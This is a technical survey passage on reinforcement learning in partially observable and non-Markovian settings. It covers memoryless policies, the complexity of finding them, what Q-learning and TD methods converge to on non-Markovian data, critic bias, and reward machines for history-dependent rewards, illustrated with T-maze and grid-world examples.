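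Singh and colleagues compare their result to zero-sum games, where a player may need to randomise because the opponent's move is hidden. As in those games, the best probabilities are not always equal. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) constructs problems in which the best memoryless policy must give positive probability to all K actions at a single observation. In one of them, each action needs a different probability.

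Researchers study memoryless policies mainly because the alternatives take so much computation. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, test random memoryless policies as a substitute for estimating the hidden state, which they call notoriously expensive. But this substitute can give up a lot of reward. In the two-state problem, the coin-flip policy earns 0, while a policy that remembers one action earns 10.

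### The best policy depends on where the agent starts

In an MDP, a single policy is optimal from every state. In a partially observable problem, there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal from every state. V(1) is highest at p = 19/36, where it equals 1/36, so an agent that knows it starts in state 1 should choose A slightly more than half the time. From state 2, the best p is 17/36. If both starts are equally likely, the expected return is −9(2p − 1)², which is highest at p = 1/2.

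The T-maze has the same conflict between its two starting squares. Raising the probability of turning upward increases the value of the blue square and decreases the value of the red one by the same amount, so no memoryless policy is best for both, even though the agent sees the colour clearly at the start. Singh and colleagues prove that this conflict can occur for both observations and hidden states.

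"The best memoryless policy" is therefore undefined until we choose how to weight the starting points. Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, weight them by the probability of starting at each. Singh and colleagues object that this overemphasizes the start of a problem that never ends, and recommend using the average reward per step. In the two-state problem that average is −(2p − 1)², so the fair coin is best from any start. For a task like the T-maze, which ends after one turn, the starting distribution is the natural choice. The designer must then make sure it matches the distribution the agent will face in use, since a different mix of starts can change which policy is best.

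### How hard it is to find the best policy

Complexity theorists state these problems as yes-or-no questions: given a complete model and a target, does any permitted policy have an expected return of at least the target? An algorithm can solve any problem in P in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. For problems in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take far longer to solve. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

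| What the policy may use | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The full state (an MDP) | P-complete |
| The current observation, with one fixed action for each | NP-complete |
| The current observation, with random choices | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| The whole history, over a finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| The whole history, over an infinite discounted horizon | Undecidable |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves the results for MDPs and for finite-horizon POMDPs. It also shows that, even with unlimited time to compute the optimal policy in advance, there is most likely no efficient way to store that policy and carry it out. Madani and colleagues (1999) proved the undecidability result, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP.

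Littman proved the result for deterministic memoryless policies in 1994. Checking one such policy is easy because it means solving only one linear equation per hidden state, but there are too many policies to check them all. With 100 observations and 2 actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In an MDP, an algorithm can avoid this search by improving the action at each state separately, but when states are hidden, the best action at one observation may depend on the actions chosen at all the others.

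Allowing random choices can make the best policy harder to find. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) show this in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* for an agent that observes nothing. Finding the best single action for it to repeat only requires trying each action in turn, but finding the best fixed distribution from which to draw its actions is NP-hard.

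The proof turns a question about networks into a decision problem. Each point of the network is both a state and an action, and picking a point moves the agent there. The agent incurs a penalty whenever it picks the same point twice in a row or two linked points in succession. One of the best strategies is to pick evenly at random from the largest possible set of points with no links among them. The lowest achievable penalty therefore gives the size of that set, and finding that size is a known NP-hard problem.

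A small fixed memory doesn't avoid these results. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a policy with k memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger POMDP, whose states pair each hidden state with the contents of the memory. However, these are all worst-case results, and some POMDPs, such as the T-maze, are easy to solve by hand.

### How much memoryless policies lose in practice

In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, Cohen and Parmentier (2022) computed optimal memoryless policies for problems from a public library of POMDPs. On 60% of these problems, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best history-dependent one. This surprised them because the literature generally treated memoryless policies as useless.

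Their policies may use a different rule at each time step, so they have a clock. In the two-state problem, such a policy can alternate and earn the full 10, whereas a memoryless policy without a clock earns at most 1/36. The 60% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for an agent that always applies the same rule. The library is also a collection of test problems, so practitioners can't use the figure to estimate how likely a new problem is to need memory.

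Cohen and Parmentier also use memoryless policies, but within a planner that uses memory. At each step, the planner takes the agent's current belief about the hidden state and finds the best plan, assuming the agent will be memoryless from then on. The agent carries out only the first action, updates its belief and plans again. This method performed competitively with a leading POMDP solver, which suggests that in many of these problems it is more important for the agent to remember the past than for its plans to account for what it will remember later.

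### Violations that do no harm

The Markov property can fail without making memory useful. Let Q⋆(h, a) be the best expected return available after history h if the agent takes action a now. A deterministic memoryless policy is optimal exactly when, at every history it can reach, its action has the highest Q⋆. Such a policy can exist even if histories that end in the same observation lead to quite different forecasts, as long as the same action is best after all of them. A violation is harmful if no memoryless policy is optimal, and the harm is the difference in expected return between the best history-dependent policy and the best memoryless one. The harm is 0.5 in the T-maze and about 9.97 in the two-state problem when the agent starts in state 1.

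Pendrith and McGarity give an example in which it is zero. The agent makes two choices in a row, each between actions 0 and 1, and receives a reward at the end:

| First action | Reward if the second is 0 | Reward if the second is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

At the second choice the agent sees the same observation whatever it did first, so the reward violates the Markov property. But a policy that always takes action 1 earns 2, the highest reward in the table. Under this policy, the agent doesn't need to remember its first action because it is always action 1.

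This changes if the agent doesn't control the first action. Suppose an older controller makes the first choice by tossing a fair coin. An agent that remembers the result can match it and earn (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 on average. An agent without memory does best by choosing 0, which earns 0.5 on average. The violation now lowers the average reward by 1, even though the reward table is the same. A practitioner who finds a violation harmless for one controller should therefore check again before replacing or restricting part of that controller.

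In the example, a policy that takes action 0 both times earns only 1, but changing either choice alone lowers the reward to 0 or −2. In an MDP, any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing its action at a single state. When the Markov property fails, a search that changes one choice at a time can get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

Adding memory can also make an optimal policy possible without restoring the Markov property. *The act of remembering* (2020) gives the agent actions that write to a memory and adds the memory's contents to its observation. In one of its tasks, the enlarged environment is still not an MDP, but a memoryless policy in it is optimal for the original problem. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* studies a broader version of this idea, in which a designer may merge histories that have the same optimal action values even if they lead to different forecasts.

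The size of a violation in the data is therefore a poor measure of how much reward an agent loses by ignoring it. If a robot's camera shows clouds drifting past a window, the next frame is always easier to predict from two frames than from one, but remembering the clouds won't help the robot sort parcels. In a T-maze with a corridor of 1,000 squares, the starting colour improves the forecast only at the final turn, but an agent that forgets it loses half the achievable reward.

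Even a harmless violation can mislead a learning algorithm. Pendrith and McGarity show that in their two-choice example, the standard one-step Q-learning algorithm eventually drifts away from the optimal policy, even if it starts with it.

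## What standard learning algorithms converge to on non-Markovian data

In the two-choice example, one-step Q-learning values each first action by the estimate it has stored for the next observation. That observation is the same after either action, so both get the same value, and the learned values don't favor the one that leads to a reward of 2. Under fairly mild conditions, Q-learning still converges when the data are non-Markovian, but to the solution of a different problem, which depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data.

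### The effective MDP

An algorithm that treats observations as states needs one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each observation and action. When several hidden states share an observation, the algorithm averages over them. Allen and colleagues call the resulting model the effective MDP:

r̄(o, a) = ∑ₛ w(s | o) r(s, a)

P̄(o′ | o, a) = ∑ₛ w(s | o) ∑ₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(o′ | s′)

The weight w(s | o) is the share of visits to observation o on which the hidden state is s, with later visits counting for less:

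w(s | o) = E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, oₜ = o) ] / E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ 1(oₜ = o) ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The weights depend on the policy because it influences which hidden states the agent visits. In an ordinary MDP, each observation corresponds to only one state, so that state's weight is always 1, whatever the policy.

The two-state problem from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Action A earns +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2 and always leads to state 2, while B does the reverse. An agent that chooses A with probability p therefore spends a fraction p of its time in state 2, in the long run, and the average rewards in its data are

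r̄(A) = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

r̄(B) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the agent chooses A 80% of the time, A's average reward is −0.6 and B's is +0.6. If it chooses A 20% of the time, these averages swap, although the environment is the same.

### Two ways to estimate a value

One-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), moves its estimate of V(oₜ) towards rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) after every step. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. TD(1), or Monte Carlo estimation, instead waits until the episode ends and averages the complete returns that followed each observation. In an MDP the two methods converge to the same values.

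In the T-maze they don't. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent always walks to the junction and turns upward with probability p, regardless of the starting colour.

| Observation | Averaged returns | One-step TD |
|---|---|---|
| Blue start | p | 1/2 |
| Red start | 1 − p | 1/2 |
| Corridor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The correct turn is up after blue and down after red, so the averaged returns are the chances of making those turns, p for blue and 1 − p for red. The TD values can be found by working backwards from the junction. Half of the visits to the junction follow a blue start and half follow a red one, so its value is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. The corridor gives no reward and leads to the junction, so its value is also ½. Both starting squares lead to the corridor, so their values are ½ as well. For an agent that always turns up, the true values are 1 for the blue start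 and 0 for the red.

Bootstrapping loses the colour because the reward arrives after the colour has disappeared from the observations. The reward updates only the junction's estimate, which blue and red episodes share. Bootstrapping updates the starting squares from the corridor's estimate, which is also a single number for both colours. More data doesn't help, since ½ is the exact solution of the Bellman equation for the effective MDP.

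TD(λ) lies between the two methods. The formula that Allen and colleagues derive for it amounts to this: the algorithm computes values as if, at each step, the hidden state had a probability 1 − λ of being replaced by a random one with the same observation, drawn with the weights w. In a T-maze with L corridor squares, the goal's location has to survive L + 1 such steps to reach the junction, so

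V(blue) = ½ + λᴸ⁺¹(p − ½)

For an agent that always turns upward, λ = 0.9 gives the blue square a value of 0.77 if the corridor has 5 squares, but 0.502 if it has 50. The difference between the estimates at two values of λ, called the λ-discrepancy, can therefore be used to test for missing information.

Averaged returns are noisier because each return includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. They also give ½ to each of the two turns at the junction, so the agent can't use them to choose between the turns.

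### When Q-learning converges

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and bootstraps from the best next action. With an agent state z in place of a true state, its update is

Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a) ]

where α is a step size that shrinks over time. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that these estimates converge with probability 1, even if the next observation depends on the whole history. They assume finitely many agent states and actions, and three further conditions:

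- The behaviour policy is fixed and chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the agent state.
- The process is ergodic, so averages over one long run settle at fixed values that don't depend on how the run began.
- The agent keeps visiting every combination of agent state and action.

The proof splits each update into three parts: the average step that Q-learning would take if the agent state were Markovian, random noise, and the error from ignoring history. This error is the difference between a forecast based on the full history and one based on the agent state. It can be large at any given moment, but the agent-state forecast is the average of the full-history forecasts over all histories that share that agent state, so the errors cancel in the long run.

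Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a surrogate MDP whose rewards and transitions are the long-run averages in the data. When the agent state is the current observation of a POMDP, this surrogate has the same form as the effective MDP, but its weights are undiscounted long-run visit frequencies.

*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) proves convergence to the same kind of limit under weaker assumptions. The theorem requires only that, for each agent state and action, the average cost and the frequencies of the next states converge. It covers POMDPs, problems with continuous states rounded to a grid, and some problems with several learning agents.

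### Why convergence does not make the policy good

If the behaviour policy in the two-state problem chooses A 80% of the time and γ = 0.9, B earns an average of 0.6 per step in the one-state surrogate. Q-learning therefore converges to Q(B) = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and Q(A) = −0.6 + 0.9 · 6 = 4.8, and the learned policy always chooses B. The true value of that policy is −10 from state 1 and −8 from state 2, because B's average reward is positive only when B is chosen rarely. In general, Q-learning recommends whichever action the behaviour policy chooses less often, and always choosing that action loses 1 on every step after the first.

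The behaviour policy can also determine whether the result is good or worthless in less contrived problems. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) tested Q-learning on a problem with six hidden states, two observations and two actions, using three behaviour policies that differed only in how often they chose each action.

| Chance of choosing action 0 after each observation | Value of the learned policy |
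|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.633 |

The best deterministic memoryless policy is also worth 2.633, so one of the three behaviour policies led to the best possible deterministic memoryless result, and another led to a policy worth nothing. Giving the agent a two-step clock raised the best result to 6.793, but with a poorly chosen behaviour policy it got only 0.532.

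In Kara and Yüksel's example, a machine breaks down whenever a hidden disturbance is present. The disturbance also makes repairs fail. At each step, an existing disturbance continues with probability 0.6, and if there is none, one starts with probability 0.1. The operator sees only whether the machine works. A broken machine costs 1.5 per step and a repair costs 1, with a discount factor of 0.7. After exploring with random repairs, Q-learning produces a policy that repairs the machine whenever it is broken, at a total discounted cost of about 1.66. If the agent state also includes the machine's condition one step earlier, the learned policy repairs the machine only when it has been broken for two steps in a row, and the cost falls to about 1.59.

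The difference comes from how often repairs succeed in the example. In the exploratory data, about 53% of repair attempts succeed, but that average includes machines that have stayed broken only because nobody tried to repair them. Once the agent tries to repair every breakdown immediately, it always acts just after the disturbance has struck, and its success rate drops to 40%. Waiting one step raises the rate to 60%.

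These theorems don't cover Q-learning as practitioners usually run it. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent mostly takes the action it currently rates highest, so the behaviour policy changes as it learns. Sinha and colleagues point out that their proof covers neither this rule nor neural networks. In the two-state problem, once an ε-greedy agent switches to B, it starts to collect data in which A has the higher average reward.

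Q-learning also produces a deterministic policy, although the best memoryless policy may need to randomise. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) proves convergence for a version that adds a bonus for randomness and so produces a randomised policy. According to the paper, this policy isn't guaranteed to be the best one based on the agent state, because the limit still depends on the behaviour policy.

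### When the limit is close to the true values

Chandak and colleagues bound the error in terms of forecasts. Suppose that, after every history, the agent state's forecast of the next observation is within ε of the forecast from the full history. (They measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two forecasts give to any event.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values that Q-learning reaches differ from the optimal values of a fully history-dependent agent by at most

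ε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9 this bound is 100ε. No value can exceed 10, so a forecast error of 0.01 keeps the value error within a tenth of the range, but at 0.1 the bound covers the whole range and guarantees nothing. Kara and Yüksel object that requiring accuracy after every possible history is too strict for POMDPs, where forecasts are often good on average but poor after a few unlikely histories. They use average errors to show that a policy learned from a window of recent observations can be nearly optimal.

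Chandak and colleagues also study learning from a finite amount of data. The error from ignoring history vanishes in the long run, but they could not find a good bound on how quickly it does so. They call this the "curse of non-Markovianity".

Q-learning can converge to the true optimal values even when the next state depends on more of the history than the agent state captures. Sultan Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for Q-value-uniform processes, in which any two histories with the same agent state have the same optimal value for every action. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to every agent state.

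One of its examples has four states and only one action. With γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| State | Next state | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ or b₁, equally likely | 0.24 | 4.74 |
| a₂ | b₁ | 0 | 4.74 |
| b₁ | a₁ or b₂, equally likely | 0.76 | 5.26 |
| b₂ | a₁ | 1 | 5.26 |

Suppose a designer merges a₁ with a₂ and b₁ with b₂. The merged process is not Markovian, because it stays in the merged state a half the time if the hidden state is a₁, and never if it is a₂. But the rewards exactly offset this difference, so a₁ and a₂ have the same value. In the thesis's experiment, Q-learning converged to the correct values.

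The proof treats each history as having its own version of the Q-learning update. On average, each version multiplies the distance to the optimal values by at most γ. All versions have the same target values, so the order in which histories occur doesn't matter and the limit doesn't depend on the behaviour policy. The condition is also necessary, because a table with one entry per agent state and action can't hold two different optimal values in the same entry.

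The condition is stricter than requiring some memoryless policy to be optimal. In the two-choice example, always choosing 1 is optimal, but choosing 1 at the second step is worth −2 or 2 depending on the first action, so the process is not Q-value-uniform. A practitioner can rarely check the condition in advance, because it depends on the optimal values the agent is trying to learn.

### Designed agent states

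In all of these results, the rule for updating the agent state is given. *Adaptive Agent Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) lets the agent choose the rule from a family with adjustable parameters. It replaces the maximum in Q-learning with a smooth version, controlled by a temperature τ, so the agent chooses better-rated actions more often instead of always choosing the best-rated one. The paper proves that this soft Q-learning converges for every rule in the family, under conditions like those of Chandak and colleagues.

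Two gaps remain between the resulting policy and an optimal one. The first comes from smoothing, which lowers value in the surrogate by at most τ log|A| / (1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.69, and lowering τ reduces it. The second comes from information the agent state leaves out and from the behaviour policy's influence on the averages. Velicheti and colleagues give no bound on this second gap for a general non-Markovian environment.

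They therefore judge each update rule by running its learned policy in the real environment and measuring the return, then adjust the parameters and repeat. The learned Q-values would be an unreliable measure of performance. In the two-state problem, the Q-values imply a return of 6 for a policy that earns −10 or −8.

### Policy gradients from complete returns

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a random policy directly, in the direction that increases the expected return J(θ). To see why they don't need the Markov property, write the probability of a whole episode as a product:

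Pr(o₀) ∏ₜ πθ(aₜ | oₜ) p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The environment's factors can depend on the full history, but they don't contain θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every environment term. Since an action can't affect earlier rewards, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∑ₜ γᵗ gₜ ∇ log πθ(aₜ | oₜ) ]

where gₜ is the complete return from step t. Averaging the bracketed quantity over episodes gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, provided the agent collects those episodes with its current policy. In the two-state problem, starting from state 1, following the exact gradient leads to the best memoryless policy, p = 19/36, whereas Q-learning recommends one of the two fixed actions.

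The estimate is unbiased only for the chosen class of policies. In the T-maze, a memoryless policy still can't earn more than ½. The method can also stop at a local optimum, such as choosing 0 both times in the two-choice example. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* enlarges the class by deriving a gradient for both the rule that chooses actions and the rule that updates the agent state, so the agent can use the reward to learn what to remember.

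### How a critic introduces bias

Complete returns are noisy, so many methods add a critic, a second estimator that learns values while the policy (the actor) learns to act. Subtracting the critic's value for the current observation from gₜ reduces the noise without adding bias, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action taken. Replacing gₜ with rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁), by contrast, brings back bootstrapping.

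Suppose the T-maze's starting square has an exit that gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, and the agent always turns up at the junction. It should walk on from blue, which gives 1, and take the exit on red, for an average of 0.8. If it initially walks on equally often from both colours, a one-step critic values the corridor at ½. The exit then looks better on both colours, so the gradient estimate makes the agent more likely to take it on both, and the agent ends up with 0.6. A gradient estimate based on complete returns favours walking on from blue and exiting on red.

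Developers who train in a simulator can give the critic the hidden state, which the actor won't see after deployment. This works for a memoryless actor, but *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) shows that it can fail when the actor uses the history. At the T-maze's junction, an actor that remembers the colour will probably earn 1 and one that has forgotten it will earn ½ on average, although the hidden state is the same. A critic that sees only the hidden state must give both the same value, which biases the gradient. Baisero removes the bias by giving the critic the history as well.

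Hansen, Ögren and Ernst (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the hidden state and the actor's memory together determine the probability of everything that follows under the current policy, so the critic doesn't need to process the history separately. In their pursuit experiments, a critic given these two inputs learned faster and led to better policies than one that used the full history. Its advantage over the biased critic was slight, even in an arena with walls, where the actor's memory held information that the hidden state did not.

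## Rewards that depend on history and how to make them Markovian

When the transitions are Markovian and only the reward depends on history, the repair is often simple because the designer usually wrote the reward rule and knows which past events it refers to. A small automaton can track those events, and adding its current state to what the agent observes restores the Markov property. The problem is harder if nobody knows the rule, if the rewards are noisy, or if the rule requires unlimited counting.

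### Decision processes with history-dependent rewards

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced the NMRDP in 1996. It has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, and the agent sees the state, but the reward is a function of the whole sequence of states so far:

rₜ = R(s₀, s₁, …, sₜ)

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A pill at noon earns a reward if the last one was at 4 a.m., but a penalty if it was at 11 a.m. Decision processes with non-Markovian rewards (NMRDPs) also cover some tasks that no Markovian reward on the given state can express.

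There are infinitely many state sequences, so the designer can't list a reward for each. Bacchus and colleagues instead specified rewards in past linear temporal logic, which adds operators about earlier steps to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). For example, ⊖f means that f was true at the previous step, and ◇f means that f is true now or was true at some earlier step. A reward function is a list of formulas, each with a number. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true.

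Suppose a robot should earn 1 for bringing coffee to an office, but only once. Let d stand for "the robot is in the office and has visited the coffee cell":

d = office ∧ ◇coffee

The formula that earns the reward is

d ∧ ¬⊖◇d

In words, the robot is in the office after visiting the coffee cell, and this was not true at any earlier step. If the designer left out the second condition and attached the reward to d alone, the robot could fetch one coffee and then collect 1 on every step it stayed in the office.

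Software can turn such a formula into memory because each operator has a simple update rule. The formula ◇coffee is true now if the robot is at the coffee cell now, or if ◇coffee was true one step ago. One stored bit is therefore enough to track ◇coffee without storing the history, and a second bit does the same for ◇d. Only three of the four combinations of these bits can occur, because the robot can't deliver coffee without first visiting the coffee cell.

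### The coffee task on a 5×5 grid

These three combinations are the states of a reward machine. In the definition that *RM-VLM* (2026) uses, a reward machine reads the set of relevant events at each step, moves to a new machine state and pays a reward that depends on its old and new states. For the coffee task, the table is short:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
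| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee cell | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | Done | 1 |
| Any | Anything else | Unchanged | 0 |

Let the coffee cell be at the left end of the grid's top row and the office at the right end. The robot moves up, down, left or right, and its moves always succeed. On the grid alone, the reward violates the Markov property at the cell just left of the office:

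Pr(r = 1 | left of office, move right, no coffee yet) = 0

Pr(r = 1 | left of office, move right, coffee but no delivery yet) = 1

The reward becomes Markovian if we pair each of the 25 cells with each of the 3 machine states, which gives 75 product states. When the robot moves, the grid determines the new cell as before, and the table determines the new machine state and the reward from the old machine state and the new cell. The next pair and the reward therefore depend only on the current pair and the action. For example, moving right from (left of office, has coffee) gives a reward of 1, whatever route the robot took to reach that pair.

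The robot can't reach all 75 pairs. For example, it can't be at the coffee cell in the state "no coffee", because arriving there changes the machine state. If the episode ends at delivery, the robot can reach only 49 pairs: 24 without coffee, 24 with coffee and the final pair.

Suppose the robot starts just left of the office, with γ = 0.9. Under the best product policy, it walks three cells left to the coffee and then four cells right to the office, for a value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. A deterministic memoryless policy on the grid can't produce this route, because it would have to move the robot left and later right from the same cell. The best such policy brings the robot back along the second row, which takes two more moves and lowers the value to 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. If the robot instead started in the bottom-left corner, the violation would do no harm, because the robot could walk up to the coffee and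 then right to the office without visiting any cell twice.

### Which policies carry over, and how the product grows

Thiébaux and colleagues call an MDP equivalent to an NMRDP when the two have matching starting states and actions, every transition in one corresponds to exactly one transition in the other with the same probability, and matching sequences earn the same rewards. The product meets these conditions. Each sequence of cells determines one sequence of machine states, so it corresponds to exactly one sequence of pairs.

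Any policy for the product therefore becomes a history-dependent policy for the original problem with the same value. The agent runs the machine on its history and takes the action that the policy gives for the resulting pair. An optimal policy for the product is optimal among all history-dependent policies for the NMRDP, because memory beyond the current state can't improve on the best stationary policy in an MDP. The agent has to keep running the machine after deployment, though, because the guarantee no longer holds if it loses the machine state.

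The number of states the repair requires depends on which parts of the history affect the reward. Suppose the robot must collect n items before going to the office. If the order is fixed, the machine needs n + 2 states, one for each level of progress and one for "done". If the robot may collect them in any order, the machine must track which ones it has, which takes 2ⁿ + 1 states. With ten items on the 5×5 grid, the product has 300 states in the first case and 25,625 in the second.

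A small change in the wording of a rule can have a similar effect. A reward for giving a pill if there was none in the previous seven hours requires tracking only the time since the last pill, which has eight possible values when the robot acts hourly. A reward that depends on whether the patient took a pill exactly eight hours ago requires one bit for each of the last eight hours, which gives 256 combinations. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a translation that leaves out distinctions that can no longer affect the reward, but finding those distinctions can itself take memory exponential in the length of the formulas.

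### Learning a policy when the machine state is known

An algorithm that treats every pair as a separate state wastes data, because the floor of the grid doesn't change when the robot picks up coffee. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, use this to split the transition probabilities into two factors:

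P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(q′ | q, s′)

Here s is the environment state and q is the machine state. Their algorithm, QR-Max, is based on R-Max, which assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, and so explores it. On the coffee product, R-Max must learn 25 · 3 · 4 = 300 combinations of cell, machine state and action. QR-Max learns 100 combinations of cell and action, and separately 75 combinations of machine state and new cell. If the machine is deterministic, each of the 75 needs only one observation. At the 39 visits per environment action that Trapasso and colleagues use in their experiments, R-Max needs 11,700 visits and QR-Max needs 3,975 observations. With the 1,025-state machine for ten items in any order, R-Max needs about 4 million and QR-Max about 30,000.

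The paper proves that, with high probability, QR-Max is more than ε worse than optimal on only a limited number of steps. The bound on this number grows roughly in proportion to |S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q, where m_E and m_Q are the numbers of observations that each environment and machine component needs. The corresponding count for R-Max is |S||Q||A|m.

The experiments used grid worlds in which moves sometimes went wrong. The table gives the average number of training steps, over ten runs, before a policy became statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one. QRM is a version of Q-learning that uses each real move to update the values for every machine state.

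| Grid | QR-Max | QR-Max with the machine given | R-Max | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| 12×9, with obstacles | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15×15, with two coffee machines | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

On these three grids, QR-Max needed 3 to 11 times fewer steps than R-Max, which is less than the "one to two orders of magnitude" in the paper's introduction. In the last grid, a nearby coffee machine led to a reward of 1 and a distant one to a reward of 1,000, and QRM spent most of its training on the nearby one. These results all assume that the agent observes the reward machine's state at every step, even if it doesn't know the reward machine's rules.

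### Checking whether the same transition pays differently

A practitioner who didn't write the reward function can check whether it is Markovian by comparing the logged rewards for each transition (s, a, s′) that occurs more than once. If rewards have no noise, different rewards for the same transition prove that the reward depends on something outside the transition. In the coffee task, the move into the office pays 0 in some records and 1 in others. The practitioner can then look for an earlier event that separates the two groups, such as a visit to the coffee cell. If no event in the log separates them, the cause may be an unrecorded variable.

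The comparison has to include the next state s′, because a robot that sometimes slips can earn different rewards for the same action when it lands in different cells.

The reward may still depend on history even if every repeated transition in the log gives the same reward. If the controller always fetches coffee first, the first arrival at the office always gives a reward of 1, so the check does not reveal the dependence. The check also needs transitions that repeat, so with continuous sensor readings the analyst first has to group similar ones.

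When rewards are noisy, seeing two different rewards for the same transition doesn't show that the reward depends on history. Suppose the robot has visited the coffee cell before half of its arrivals at the office. If it receives a reward of 1 only after visiting the coffee cell, it is rewarded on half of its arrivals, just as it would be if a coin flip decided the reward. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing arrivals that follow a coffee visit with those that don't. The robot is always rewarded after a coffee visit if the reward depends on history, but only half the time if it depends on a coin flip.

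When the effect is weaker, the comparison has to be statistical. If the office gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 after coffee and 0.4 otherwise, ten arrivals with coffee and ten without are too few, because the expected difference of 0.2 is smaller than its standard error of 0.22. With 200 of each, the standard error is about 0.05 and the difference is clear. An analyst who tests 100 irrelevant past events at the 5% significance level should expect about five to appear to matter by chance. It is safer to pick the event using half of the log and test it on the other half.

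### Learning the machine from rewards

If the reward rule is unknown, the agent can try to infer an automaton from the histories that earned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes an agent that alternates between learning a policy and learning an automaton. While learning a policy with its current automaton, the agent stores every history and whether it earned the reward. A standard automaton-learning algorithm then finds an automaton that fits the stored histories, and the agent adds the automaton's state to its observation and resumes learning the policy.

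They tried two such algorithms. L\* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The agent checks whether a particular history earns the reward by trying to reproduce it, and checks whether the current automaton is correct by exploring until it meets a counterexample. EDSM uses only the stored histories. It starts with a tree that has a branch for every history and repeatedly merges states, as long as no merged state contains both rewarded and unrewarded histories.

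With L\*, the method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, provided that a finite automaton can express the reward and that the underlying learning algorithm converges and keeps trying every action. But the theorem doesn't bound the time this takes, which can be very long. For example, in a grid where each move succeeds 60% of the time, a particular sequence of ten moves succeeds in only about 0.6% of attempts.

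The first experiments used a slot machine with several arms that gave a reward, for example, when the agent pulled arm 1 four times and then arm 3. Ordinary Q-learning and R-Max got no reward because there is only one state, so their final policies always pull the same arm. L\* did much better than EDSM here because the agent can reproduce any sequence of pulls.

In the second set, a robot cleaned stains and picked fruit on a 5×5 grid, and its moves succeeded 60% of the time. In one task, fruit earned the extra reward only after the robot had cleaned all the stains. R-Max with the correct automaton found the optimal policy in about 2 million steps. With EDSM, it had a suboptimal policy after about 8 million steps and eventually found the optimal one, while L\* made little progress. When the reward instead required two moves to the right just before picking fruit, L\* reached the optimal policy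 after about 10 million steps and EDSM got stuck. When both rules applied, none of the methods that had to learn the automata found an optimal policy.

Gaon and Brafman assume deterministic rewards. Their approach fails when rewards are noisy, because the same events can then produce different rewards and no deterministic reward machine can reproduce that. Even when no two histories conflict, the learner may add states to explain random differences. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, uses machines that output probability distributions over rewards. The agent must know a bound on the noise, and it accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within that bound of the machine's expected reward. When a history contradicts the machine, the agent first tries to adjust the expected rewards.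 If this fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting histories.

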